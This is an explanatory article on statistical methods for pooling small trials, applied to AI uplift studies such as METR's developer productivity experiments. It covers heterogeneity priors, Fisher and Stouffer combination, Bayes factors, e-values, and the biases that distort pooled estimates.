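The half-normal priors did best, so Friede and colleagues recommend them for rare diseases. But the simulated effects varied by amounts that are plausible under these priors. A narrow prior would do worse if the effect varied far more than the analyst expected. At the success rates in the toy trials, a scale of 0.5 corresponds to about 9 percentage points, close to the scale of the prior that gave an interval of 1 to 19.

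A field with many past meta-analyses can use them to improve on a default. In *Predictive distributions were developed for the extent of heterogeneity in meta-analyses*, Rhodes, Turner and Higgins (2015) used 6,492 Cochrane meta-analyses to estimate how much effects vary in different medical settings. In *Incorporating genuine prior information about between-study heterogeneity*, Ren, Oakley and Stevens (2017) propose also asking experts how widely they expect treatment effects to vary. They object to the common practice of assuming a single effect because there are too few studies to estimate tau, and argue that the choice of model should depend on what the reader wants to learn.

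AI safety has too few trials to supply a prior of this kind, but the same statistical model can pool things other than trials. A 2026 laboratory trial used it to combine results across biology tasks, and HiBayES, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, applies it to tests of AI models.

### What a single trial leaves out

Often only one trial is available. Its confidence interval covers the uncertainty from having a limited number of participants, but not the possibility that the effect would differ in another setting. Toy trial 3, with 15 successes against 10, has an interval of −7 to +27 points, which is reasonable for the effect in that trial. If true effects vary between trials with a tau of 10 points, the interval for the average effect across similar trials is −16 to +36 points.

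When two studies disagree, a reader has reason to widen the interval. If one of them is removed, the disagreement disappears and the reported uncertainty may shrink, although the reader now knows less. Van Zwet, Więcek and Gelman (2025), in *Meta-analysis with a single study*, explain that the interval is now for the effect in a single setting instead of an average across settings, a change that goes unnoticed.

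A single trial can't separate the two sources of error, because it shows only their sum. Van Zwet and colleagues therefore estimated how average effects and values of tau are distributed across 1,635 Cochrane meta-analyses in medicine, which had at least five studies each and contained 18,368 trials in total. They use these two distributions as the priors for a new trial. The effects are in standard deviations of the outcome, or on a roughly comparable scale where the outcome is yes or no. The median tau was 0.16, and half of the values lay between 0.09 and 0.30. The median size of the average effect was 0.28, so the variation between studies was typically about half as large as the effect.

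In their worked example, a trial's estimated effect and standard error are both 0.7, so p is 0.32 and the ordinary interval runs from −0.7 to 2.1. Adding the prior on tau leaves the estimate of the average at 0.7 but widens the interval to −0.9 to 2.2. Adding the prior on the average effect lowers the estimate to 0.17, with an interval from −0.5 to 1.0, because effects as large as 0.7 are uncommon in the database. The probability that the effect is positive is 72% in that trial and 67% on average across similar ones.

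To test the method, van Zwet and colleagues simulated a copy of the database in which they knew the true effects. The ordinary 95% interval from a single trial contained the average effect 82% of the time, and 63% of the time if the trial was significant. The method's intervals contained it 93% of the time, and 94% if the trial was significant. The method's estimates were also closer to the truth overall, by as much as if the sample size had more than doubled, though the ordinary estimate was better when the true effect was large.

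The good coverage is partly a result of the simulation's design, since Van Zwet and colleagues drew the simulated effects from the same distributions that they used as priors. A check on the real trials confirmed the gain in accuracy but didn't test the coverage of the intervals. They also stress that their probabilities apply to a trial drawn at random from Cochrane's database. Anyone applying the method to a particular trial has to judge whether that trial is special, and a trial of AI tools is outside that population. Van Zwet and colleagues want researchers to keep publishing the ordinary estimate and standard error so that others can combine them later. *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study* (Röver and Friede, 2025) addresses the related problem of turning one earlier study into a prior for the next.

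### METR's trial of AI and developer productivity

A trial by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, shows how much depends on the borrowed prior. METR studies software developers partly because their productivity bears on how fast AI could accelerate AI research. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden, and the tasks took about two hours each.

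Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, which implies a p-value of about 0.03. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' own predictions, and the analysis adjusted for this. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

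Someone who counts only significant results would accept this result. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from it, because the developers knew their large, mature projects unusually well and AI might help more with small new projects or unfamiliar code. That possibility is a reason to expect tau to be well above zero.

In 2026 an independent reanalysis applied the single-study method to METR's result, using one deliberately vague prior, two from medical trials, and two from economics. The estimate for METR's own developers hardly changed, and its interval still excluded zero. For the average effect across similar trials, the best estimate was still a slowdown, of 12% to 18%. But the probability that the average effect was a slowdown was only 66% with the vague prior, 72% with the economics priors, and 77% to 79% with the medical priors.

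A simpler calculation reproduces most of this range. It uses the same METR estimate and standard error, a flat prior for the average effect, and a fixed value of tau, measured in log completion time.

| Assumed tau | 95% of true effects lie within this factor of the average | Probability that the average is a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no variation) | 99% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 79% |
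| 0.3 | 1.8 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 63% |

One trial contains no information about variation between trials, so readers can't use METR's data to choose a row. How confidently they can extend METR's estimate to other settings depends on the prior.

The borrowed priors also have weaknesses. The economics data came from only six meta-analyses. The units differ too. Van Zwet and colleagues measure effects in standard deviations, while METR's estimate is the logarithm of a ratio of times, so a tau of 0.2 doesn't mean the same thing on both scales. The reanalysis describes no conversion.

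It also isn't clear which trials count as similar. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which AI cut completion times on artificial programming tasks by 56% and 21%. On the log scale, those two results and METR's have a standard deviation of about 0.5. Some of that spread is chance, but its size suggests that effects may vary more between programming studies than the medical priors allow. If the earlier experiments belong to the same population as METR's, the reanalysis left out evidence that AI speeds developers up. If they don't, it is hard to tell what the 66% to 79% refers to.

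### What METR found when it tried again

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result is significant. An inverse-variance average of the two gives about 6% less time, with an interval from 16% less to 5% more.

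*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) quotes the same overall figure of 6% and estimates speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers. Its author chose some values that favour large speedups, to see how much selection could matter.

Averaging METR's first trial with both groups from the second gives an estimate of about 2% more time, which describes neither early nor late 2025. The DerSimonian-Laird estimate of tau for the three results is 0.14 on the log scale, which would put the first trial's probability of an average slowdown at about 86%. That estimate of tau is hardly better than a guess, because it rests on three results, treats them as independent although 10 developers took part in both experiments, and mixes variation between settings with a change in the tools. No prior on tau would have shown that the effect was changing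 over time.

METR puts little weight on the new figures. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks the estimates probably understate the speedup, and calls its data very weak evidence about how much the effect has grown since early 2025. Pooling the two groups doesn't remove this bias, because holding back the tasks where AI helps most pushes both estimates in the same direction.

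Surveys can't easily fill the gap either. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent estimated that AI increased speed by a factor of three. METR's staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, possibly because they knew how far developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial.

METR is considering running shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Another option is to assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part, and the trial would have less power to detect an effect.

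## How can evidence be added up without averaging effects?

An average only makes sense if the studies measure roughly the same thing. One uplift trial might record whether people finished a laboratory procedure, another how experts scored their written plans, and a third how many hours they took. Averaging these results would make no sense, but all three are evidence about whether AI helps people do this kind of work. Poor reporting can also prevent averaging, as when a paper gives only a p-value and says which group did better.

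In such cases an analyst can combine the strength of each study's evidence instead of the size of its effect. The toy trials' results can be averaged, giving about 10 points with a p-value of 0.01, so they are a useful check on the other methods.

### Combining p-values

The calculation starts with one-sided p-values, which count only results at least as favourable to AI as the one observed. A two-sided p-value of 0.07 could come from a trial where AI helped or from one where it hurt, so adding up two-sided values would mix the two. The one-sided value is half the two-sided one if the AI users did better, and one minus that half if they did worse.

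Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values:

X² = −2 Σ ln pᵢ

If AI made no difference in any of k independent studies, X² would follow a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, which gives the combined p-value.

Stouffer's method, named after the sociologist Samuel Stouffer, converts each p-value into a z-value, the number of standard errors from zero that would produce it:

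Z = Σzᵢ / √k

| Trial | One-sided p | −2 ln p | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.314 | 2.31 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.237 | 2.88 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.123 | 4.20 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 0.055 | 5.79 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 0.035 | 6.70 | 1.81 |
| Combined | | X² = 21.9, p = 0.016 | Z = 2.58, p = 0.005 |

Doubling Stouffer's one-sided p-value of 0.005 gives a two-sided value of 0.01, the same as the test of the averaged effect. They match because Stouffer's method becomes the usual test of an inverse-variance average when the analyst weights each z-value by one divided by the trial's standard error. Stouffer's method is worth using separately only when the z-values come from different outcomes.

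Fisher's result is weaker here because his method responds most to a single very small p-value, and the toy trials have none. Suppose instead that one trial had a one-sided p-value of 0.001 and the other four found no difference (p = 0.5 each). Fisher's method would give 0.036 and Stouffer's 0.083, so only Fisher's would be significant at the 0.05 level. McKenzie and Brennan therefore want reviewers to report which method they chose and whether another would change the result.

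### What a small combined p-value establishes

Both methods test the hypothesis that AI made no difference in any of the studies. Rejecting it means concluding that AI made a difference in at least one. The toy trials' combined p-value of 0.016 could therefore arise if AI helped only in trial 5, so it doesn't show that AI helps in general.

A combined p-value also doesn't show the size of the effect. Trial 5 had a 16-point difference among 100 people. A trial with 5,000 people per group and a difference of about 1.5 points would have nearly the same p-value, so Fisher's method would treat the two almost identically.

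The methods also fail if the tests share participants. All five toy control groups had 10 successes. Suppose they were actually one group of 50 people, and the researchers had compared five different AI systems with it. If that group did poorly by chance, all five systems would look good at once. The z-values would have a correlation of 0.5 under the null hypothesis, and the correct version of Stouffer's calculation would give a p-value of 0.07 instead of 0.005. Someone who ignored the overlap would have a false positive rate of 17% instead of the nominal 5%. Measuring several outcomes on the same participants causes the same problem. The simplest protection is the Cochrane rule that each study, or other independent unit, contributes only one result.

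### Likelihood ratios and the weight of evidence

A p-value involves only one hypothesis, that AI makes no difference. A likelihood ratio compares two. It is the probability of the observed data if one hypothesis is true, divided by their probability if the other is true. To compare an effect of δ points with no effect, using the normal approximation, the ratio for a trial with estimate yᵢ and standard error sᵢ is:

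LRᵢ = exp[(yᵢδ − δ²/2) / sᵢ²]

In trial 3, yᵢ is 10 and sᵢ² is 74, so for a 10-point effect the ratio is exp(50/74), or 2.0. The data are twice as probable if AI adds 10 points as if it adds nothing. Multiplying the ratios from independent studies combines their evidence.

| Trial | Difference (points) | Likelihood ratio, 10 points against none | Decibans | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
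| 1 | 4 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 14 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 16 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 26 |

Trial 1 counts slightly against a 10-point effect, even though its AI users did 4 points better, because 4 is closer to 0 than to 10. The same approach works for studies that measure different outcomes, as long as the analyst can say what each hypothesis predicts for each outcome. That can be difficult, because the analyst would have to decide, for example, how many hours a useful AI should save if it also raises the success rate by 10 points.

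The deciban comes from wartime codebreaking. *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (Good, 1979) describes how Alan Turing multiplied the odds on a hypothesis by a "factor" for each new piece of evidence, and took logarithms so he could add instead. Clerks recorded the scores on sheets printed in Banbury, so Turing called the unit a ban, and a tenth of it a deciban. I. J. Good, who was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, thought a deciban, a factor of about 5/4, was roughly the smallest change in evidence a person could notice.

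Turing's factor is the Bayes factor, and the philosopher Charles Peirce had already called its logarithm the weight of evidence in 1878. When both hypotheses specify exact values, the Bayes factor is simply a likelihood ratio, which Bayesian Spectacles' *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes factor?* traces back to Johann Lambert in 1760. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, gives the rule for using it:

initial log-odds + weight of evidence = final log-odds

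A reader who gave the 10-point effect a 10% chance and no effect a 90% chance would start at odds of 1 to 9, or −9.5 decibans. The toy trials add 14.1 decibans, bringing the total to 4.6, or a probability of 74%. A reader who started at 50% would end at 96%.

These numbers are smaller than the p-values might lead readers to expect. Good points out that a Bayes factor is always smaller than the reciprocal of the p-value, so a p-value of 0.005 corresponds to a Bayes factor of less than 200 against chance. No single effect size shared by all five toy trials can give a ratio much above 26, because 10 points is almost exactly the average result.

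### How the answer depends on the alternative

Few people believe that AI adds either exactly 10 points or nothing. A more realistic alternative covers a range of effects. The Bayes factor is then the average of the likelihood ratio over that range, weighted by a prior. The table shows the same five trials with several alternatives. Under each alternative, AI has the same effect in all five trials, and the normal priors have a mean of zero.

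| Alternative to "no effect" | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| Exactly 5 points | 12 |
| Exactly 10 points | 26 |
| Exactly 20 points | 0.7 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 5 points | 4.7 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 10 points | 6.1 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 20 points | 4.3 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 50 points | 1.9 |

If the prior has a standard deviation of 20 points, the Bayes factor drops from 26 to about 4. Half of that prior covers effects where AI makes people worse, which the data contradict, and much of the rest covers benefits far larger than 10 points. Limiting the prior to benefits roughly doubles the factor, to 9. A very wide prior favours the null hypothesis, though it is often meant to be neutral, because it spreads the alternative over effects that nobody observed.

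The main objection to Bayes factors is that they depend on which alternative hypothesis the analyst compares with "no effect". Two honest analysts can report Bayes factors of 26 and 4 for the same data, and a third who tests for a 20-point effect can report mild evidence that AI has no effect, even though all three calculations are correct. Readers therefore can't interpret a Bayes factor unless the analyst states the alternative, and it is better if the analyst also justifies it before seeing the data.

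If the alternative allows the effect to vary between trials, with an average of 10 points and a tau of 10 points, the factor is about 4.5 instead of 26.

When the alternative hypothesis is a range of effect sizes, an analyst testing for one shared effect has to update the prior after each trial before calculating the next Bayes factor. If the analyst instead uses the original prior, with a standard deviation of 20 points, for every toy trial, the Bayes factors are 0.42, 0.48, 0.70, 1.17 and 1.59. Their product is 0.26, which favours no effect by nearly 4 to 1, whereas the joint calculation with the same prior favours an effect by 4.3 to 1. The product would be correct if the alternative hypothesis were that the five effects are unrelated, so that the first four trials give no information about the fifth. Good notes that weights of evidence can usually be simply added only when both hypotheses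 are exact and the pieces of evidence are independent.

### Reporting likelihoods and leaving the prior to the reader

One reply to the objection is that papers shouldn't specify the alternative hypothesis at all. *Report likelihoods, not p-values*, an opinion essay, proposes that researchers publish each study's likelihood function, which gives the probability of the observed data under every effect size in some range. Readers can multiply these functions to combine studies, then apply whatever prior they like. *Frequentist Statistics are Frequently Subjective* similarly argues for reporting likelihood ratios instead of final probabilities, and for publishing raw data so that others can test hypotheses the paper left out.

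Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *Switching From Reporting p-values to Reporting Likelihood Functions* uses the example of a coin that lands heads five times and then tails. If the experimenter had planned six tosses, the p-value for a fair coin is 0.11. If the plan was to toss until the first tail, it is 0.03, so the same tosses are significant only under the second plan. Under both plans, the likelihood ratio favours a coin with a 75% chance of heads over a fair one by 3.8 to 1. Yudkowsky concludes that likelihoods have no equivalent of p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until the p-value is low enough. He suggests that reporting likelihoods instead of p-values might help with psychology's failures to replicate.

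The claim about p-hacking is too strong. Likelihoods protect against an experimenter who stops when the results look favourable, provided that the hypotheses are fixed and all the data are published, but they don't protect against missing studies. Suppose an AI makes no difference and journals publish only the trials in which its users did better. With trials the size of the toy ones, each published trial would typically multiply the ratio for a 10-point effect by 1.24. Twenty of them would give about 75 to 1 in favour of an effect that doesn't exist. If journals published every trial, the typical multiplier would be 0.46, and the ratio would soon favour no effect. An analyst who sees the data first can also pick the effect size that fits best, and the ratio for that effect is never below 1, even if the AI makes no difference.

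According to the essay, preregistration, open data and replication would still be necessary, and likelihood functions haven't been exposed to real scientific practice as much as p-values have. Its description of combining studies as just multiplying is less cautious. That description is right if every study measures the same effect. If effects vary, the likelihood has to cover both the average effect and tau, and tau is still hard to estimate from a few trials.

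A trial that reports an estimate and its standard error, whatever its p-value, already provides most of what the essay proposes, because under the normal approximation those two numbers are enough to reconstruct the whole likelihood function. Readers can't reconstruct it from a trial that reports only "not significant".

### E-values

Testing the accumulated data each time a new study arrives also raises the risk of a false alarm, even if nobody cheats. If readers test at the 0.05 threshold after each of five equal trials, a useless AI will pass at some point 14% of the time. With 20 trials, it will pass 25% of the time.

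Turing discovered that the average Bayes factor in favour of a wrong hypothesis is exactly 1, and this leads to a solution. Good illustrates this with a die that might be loaded to land on six a third of the time. Each six multiplies the odds of loading by 2, and any other number multiplies them by 4/5. If the die is fair, the average multiplier is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5, which is 1.

Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019), in *Safe Testing*, build a theory of testing on this property. An e-value is a number calculated from the data that is never negative and that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true:

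E ≥ 0, and the expected value of E ≤ 1 under every version of the null hypothesis

They compare it to a gamble in which a ticket costs one dollar and pays E dollars. If the null hypothesis is true, the buyer can't expect to profit. A payout of 20 dollars or more can then happen at most 5% of the time, because otherwise those payouts alone would bring the average above one dollar. Rejecting the null hypothesis when E is at least 20 therefore keeps the false-alarm rate to at most 5%. More generally, rejecting it when E is at least 1/α keeps the rate to at most α.

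Researchers can multiply e-values from successive trials and decide after each one whether to run another. The limit on false alarms holds even if nobody knows what rule they used to decide. This works for the same reason that a gambler who puts the whole payout from one ticket into the next still can't expect a profit, even when the decision to continue depends on the winnings so far. Grünwald and colleagues give an example in which a first trial has an e-value of 18, which is promising enough that another group tests the treatment in a slightly different population with a different prior. The product of the two e-values is still a valid e-value.

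The likelihood ratios for the toy trials are e-values if the researchers chose the 10-point alternative in advance and the normal approximation is accurate. Their running product first passes 20 after trial 5. If the trials had arrived in reverse order, the product would have reached 26 after the third trial, and the researchers could have stopped there. In a real trial nobody knows the success rate without AI, so the null hypothesis covers many possible rates, and an ordinary Bayes factor may not qualify as an e-value. Grünwald and colleagues prove that suitable e-values exist, including for tables of successes and failures like these.

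A badly chosen alternative does less harm with e-values than in a Bayesian analysis. An analyst who chose a 20-point effect as the alternative would get an e-value of 0.7 from the toy trials and miss the effect, but the false-alarm rate would still be at most 5%.

Bayesians have criticized this flexibility. Joshua Bon and Christian Robert (2024), in *A discussion of the paper "Safe testing"*, welcome the freedom to continue testing but object that in a sequence of tests only the first e-value is a coherent Bayes factor. The two products above, 0.26 and 4.3, are both valid e-values for the same trials with the same starting prior, yet they point in opposite directions. Grünwald and colleagues accept that multiplying e-values matches Bayesian updating only when each trial's prior is the posterior from the previous one. An e-value can therefore limit false alarms without being a good measure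 of how strongly to believe something. Like a combined p-value, a large product across different outcomes shows only that AI affected at least one of them.

### The cost of being able to update at any time

An e-value needs stronger data than a p-value to reach the same threshold. In a two-sided test of a normal average, Grünwald and colleagues' version rejects when the estimate is about 2.72 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.96 for the usual test. For a single analysis of all five toy trials, the chance of detecting a real 10-point effect falls from 74% to 45%. Researchers would need about 60% more participants than with the usual test to have 80% power. The toy trials pass only because the bet was on a 10-point benefit. Splitting the bet equally between a 10-point benefit and a 10-point harm halves the e-value to 13, which is below the threshold.

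The comparison is more favorable when researchers can stop early. In Grünwald and colleagues' preliminary experiments with the t-test, some trials ended sooner, so the average amount of data needed was about the same as for the standard test.

*ALL-IN meta-analysis* (ter Schure and Grünwald, 2021) applies the same idea to a body of research. Analysts can update the pooled result after every new observation, without planning the number of updates or knowing how many trials there will be. They can also use the running result to decide which trials to start, stop or expand. This version does average effects, so it needs trials with comparable outcomes.

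The method was first used during the COVID-19 pandemic, when more than ten trials were testing whether the tuberculosis vaccine BCG protected healthcare workers from infection. *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis* (Ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of 2020, before any of the trials had finished, interim data from two of them were enough to conclude that the vaccine had no clinically relevant benefit. A later analysis of seven trials put the infection rate with the vaccine at 0.98 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.27 that remains valid however often the analysts update it. An ordinary interval from the same data would run from about 0.83 to 1.16.

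Such intervals extend about three standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of two, and further when there are few data. For the toy trials, three standard errors would give −2 to 21 points, compared with 2 to 17 for the ordinary interval. The wider interval includes zero, so a reader who wanted to keep updating would have to call the evidence inconclusive.

The wider interval also allows for the bias that arises when researchers decide whether to run a trial partly from earlier results. If a useless AI gets a second trial only when its users did better in the first, the average of two trials the size of the toy ones will show a benefit of about 3 points. *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity* calls this accumulation bias and points out that it can also make a real effect look smaller. If researchers run a third trial only when the first two disagree, the averages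 will tend to understate a real effect. *Accumulation Bias in Meta-Analysis* (2019) distinguishes this from publication bias, in which the available trials are a biased selection. Accumulation bias means that some trials never happen, but each trial that does happen is an unbiased sample when it begins.

E-values deal only with accumulation bias. They limit how often a series of trials of a useless AI will ever pass the threshold, including series that ended after one trial. They don't correct the average, and they can't make up for withheld results.

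The extra width is unnecessary when nobody will add more trials. Ter Schure and colleagues give the example of five trials of the drug tecovirimat for mpox. The teams used a common protocol and launched their trials independently of each other's results, and further trials were unlikely once the outbreak had ended, so ordinary intervals were valid. Tests of AI systems are more often open-ended, because each new model gives researchers a reason to run another trial. But a new model may have a different effect, and then the accumulated e-value is evidence that at least one model had an effect, not necessarily the latest.

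### The methods compared

| Method | Input needed | Question answered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's method | One-sided p-value from each independent study | Did AI make a difference in at least one study? | No effect size, and one extreme study can decide the result |
| Stouffer's method | One-sided p-value or z-value from each independent study | The same, with more sensitivity to modest effects in many studies | No effect size, and overlapping tests exaggerate the evidence |
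| Likelihood ratio | Data, or an estimate and standard error, and two exact hypotheses | Which of two stated effects fits better, and by how much? | Ignores every other possible effect |
| Bayes factor | The same data and a prior for the effect | How far should the data shift the odds between no effect and a range of effects? | Depends heavily on the prior |
| Multiplied likelihood functions | Likelihood function, or estimate and standard error, from each study | How well does each possible effect fit all the data? | Needs a shared effect or a model of how effects vary |
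| Product of e-values | An e-value from each study, with the alternative chosen before its data | Is there evidence of an effect in at least one study, whenever testing stops? | Lower power |
| Continuously updated interval | Estimate and standard error from comparable trials | Which average effects remain plausible after any number of updates? | About 50% wider than an ordinary interval, or more with few data |

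## How often do pooled small studies turn out to be right?

Researchers can check a pooled result against a later study that is large enough to answer the same question alone. Medicine has many such comparisons, and their outcomes were very different for two heart attack treatments.

### Two treatments for heart attacks

Between 1959 and 1988, researchers ran 33 trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, in heart attack patients. Most of the trials were too small to reach significance alone. Lau, Antman and colleagues (1992), in *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*, pooled them in date order and recalculated the average after each one. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients showed 26% lower odds of death with streptokinase, with a 95% interval from 8% to 41% lower. The next 25 trials added 34,542 patients and narrowed the interval,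 but the estimate hardly changed.

Magnesium looked just as promising, but a very large trial, ISIS-4, later found no benefit. Seven small trials in the 1980s had seemed to establish that it saved lives, and by 1993 its advocates wanted doctors to start using it immediately. *Misleading meta-analysis* (Egger and Davey Smith, 1995) compares the two histories.

| | Streptokinase | Magnesium |
|---|---|---|
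| Trials needed for a pooled p-value below 0.001 | 15, over about two decades | 7, all small |
| When the pooled benefit was clear | 1977 | 1990 |
| Later large trials | GISSI (11,712 patients) and ISIS-2 (17,187) | ISIS-4 (about 58,000) |
| What the large trials found | Fewer deaths | No benefit |

Both pooled results passed a threshold of 0.001, so their p-values gave no reason for doubt, but the small amount of data might have. The seven magnesium trials had about 1,300 patients, of whom 25 died with magnesium and 53 without it. Ten more deaths among those who got magnesium would have raised the p-value to about 0.04.

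*Thresholds for statistical and clinical significance in systematic reviews with meta-analytic methods* (Jakobsen, Wetterslev and colleagues, 2014) recommends that reviewers calculate how many participants a pooled analysis needs, as they would for a single trial, and apply a stricter significance threshold until the analysis has that many. The toy trials would fall a little short, with 250 people per group when detecting a 10-point effect requires nearly 300.

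Streptokinase is the textbook success, and the large trials agreed with the pooled result. Deaths fell by 19% in GISSI, and the odds of death from heart or blood-vessel disease fell by 25% in ISIS-2. But *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction* (Boesen and Gluud, 2024) disputes that the early trials were conclusive. With a correction for testing after every new trial, the evidence became conclusive only in 1985, after GISSI had begun. The paper also objects to pooling the early trials, because some compared streptokinase with heparin and others with glucose or with nothing, and because the trials had serious risks of bias.

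When Boesen and Gluud kept only the trials with a placebo or an untreated control group, the cumulative result at one point crossed the futility boundary, meaning a worthwhile benefit looked unlikely. GISSI and ISIS-2 later showed the benefit. A reader who pooled the early trials could therefore have reached the right conclusion in 1973 or the wrong one a decade later, depending on which trials they included. Boesen and Gluud's reanalysis has the same weakness, since they didn't preregister it.

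### The record across many treatments

People remember these two cases because the outcomes were so clear, so they can't show how often pooling works. LeLorier, Grégoire and colleagues (1997), in *Discrepancies between Meta-Analyses and Subsequent Large Randomized, Controlled Trials*, took a more systematic sample. They searched four leading medical journals for adequately powered trials with at least 1,000 patients, published from 1991 to 1994, and then looked for earlier meta-analyses of the same question. Twelve trials matched 19 meta-analyses, with 40 outcomes in common. The percentages they report imply these counts:

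| Earlier pooled result | Large trial found a significant benefit | Large trial did not |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 13 | 6 |
| No significant benefit | 7 | 14 |

A significant pooled benefit therefore held up about two times in three. LeLorier and colleagues call this poor predictive ability, but they were comparing whether results were significant, and two unbiased tests of the same real effect can disagree about that. If each test had the 74% power of the pooled toy trials, they would disagree 38% of the time. The pairs in this study disagreed 33% of the time.

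The estimates themselves agreed better, pointing in the same direction for 32 of the 40 outcomes. They were never both significant in opposite directions. They differed significantly from each other for 5 outcomes, where chance alone would produce about 2. Still, some of the failures were real. A meta-analysis with 394 patients found that low-dose aspirin prevented poor growth in the womb, and a trial with 9,364 patients didn't confirm it.

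The sample is small, and its 40 outcomes come from only 12 trials, so they are not all independent. The result also depends on when the search ended. LeLorier and colleagues counted magnesium as a case of very good agreement because their search ended in 1994, before ISIS-4 appeared in 1995.

Large trials don't always agree with each other either. *Discrepancies among megatrials* compared 289 pairs of large trials that had studied the same treatment and outcome, and found compatible estimates in 73%. The same comparison also gave 73% for the large trials and meta-analyses that LeLorier and colleagues had collected. In the 1997 editorial *The Promise and Problems of Meta-Analysis*, John Bailar thought the evidence couldn't show whether large trials or meta-analyses were usually closer to the truth, but he tended to believe the large trial when both seemed well done.

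Psychology has a worse record. *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2019) covers 15 topics with both a meta-analysis and a large, preregistered replication by several laboratories. The two estimates differed significantly for 12 of the 15 topics, and on average the meta-analyses gave effects almost three times as large.

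The pooled estimates still ranked the effects fairly well, though they badly overstated their size. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, reanalysed the 15 pairs and found a correlation of 0.72 between the pooled and replicated estimates. On their fitted line, a pooled effect of 0.4 standard deviations corresponds to a replicated effect of about 0.14, and a pooled effect of 0.8 corresponds to one of about 0.46.

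### Results that never appear

Unpublished null results are the best-known reason for such overstatement. Suppose an AI system makes no difference and many teams run trials the same size as the toy trials. If journals publish every trial in which the AI users did better and half of the others, the published trials will show an average benefit of about 2 points. If journals publish none of the others, the average will be about 6 points. Pooling more trials published this way will narrow the interval but leave the average too high.

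Lewis and colleagues tested how much of the gap in psychology selection by significance could explain. They assumed the worst case, that significant results in the expected direction were published only because they were significant, so they discarded those results and pooled the rest. For the 13 meta-analyses where this was possible and the pooled effect exceeded the replicated one, the average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17 standard deviations, but 8 of the 13 estimates were still larger than the replication. Selection by significance therefore can't account for the whole gap, though the method doesn't cover journals that also prefer larger effects.

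The same check leaves the toy trials unchanged at 9.8 points, because none of them is significant and so none is discarded. A bias that favours significant results is unlikely to distort a set of non-significant ones, but a bias that favours trials where AI helped still could.

Publishing only some of the missing results can make matters worse. *Don't Trust Internal Meta-Analysis* (Vosgerau, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2018), an article on the statistics blog Data Colada, gives the example of a team with one published result at p = 0.049 and two unpublished ones at p = 0.20, one in each direction. Pooling all three gives a p-value of about 0.26. If the team decides that the unfavourable study had a flawed design and leaves it out, the p-value is 0.021.

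They also consider a team that runs ten studies of an effect that doesn't exist and finds reasons to drop half of them. The team has about a 1 in 450,000 chance of ending up with five individually significant studies, but a 33% chance that its best five are significant when pooled.

### Small choices in each analysis

A team can bias a pooled result even if it includes every study. Vosgerau and colleagues simulated 20 studies of a nonexistent effect. The simulated researchers analyzed each study in two ways and reported whichever result looked better, even if it wasn't significant. None of the 20 studies reached significance, but the pooled result had a p-value of 0.005. In a more general simulation, slight selection raised a single study's false-positive rate from 2.5% to 8%. Pooling ten such studies raised it to 83%.

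Suppose each team in the toy trials measures two unrelated outcomes, each with a 20% success rate in both groups, and reports the one where the AI users did better. A useless AI will then appear to add about 4.5 percentage points on average. This bias is easy to miss in a single trial, because chance alone typically moves the estimate by 8 points. Pooling averages out the chance error but leaves the bias.

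| Trials pooled | Chance that a useless AI shows a significant benefit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 20 | 75% |

With honest reporting, every figure in that table would be 2.5%. If the outcomes tended to rise and fall together, the figures would be smaller than those shown, because picking the better of two similar results makes less difference.

Replication often fails to correct a false pooled result after publication. In the ten-study simulation, adding one replication of the same size left the false result significant 89% of the time. Repeating all ten studies and pooling all 20 results left it significant 47% of the time.

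Vosgerau and colleagues conclude that readers should judge individual studies on their own merits. This is a strong argument for requiring each study to be significant, since a slight bias rarely makes several studies individually significant. But a real 10-point effect would meet a rule of five significant results from ten trials only 4% of the time if each trial were the size of the toy trials.

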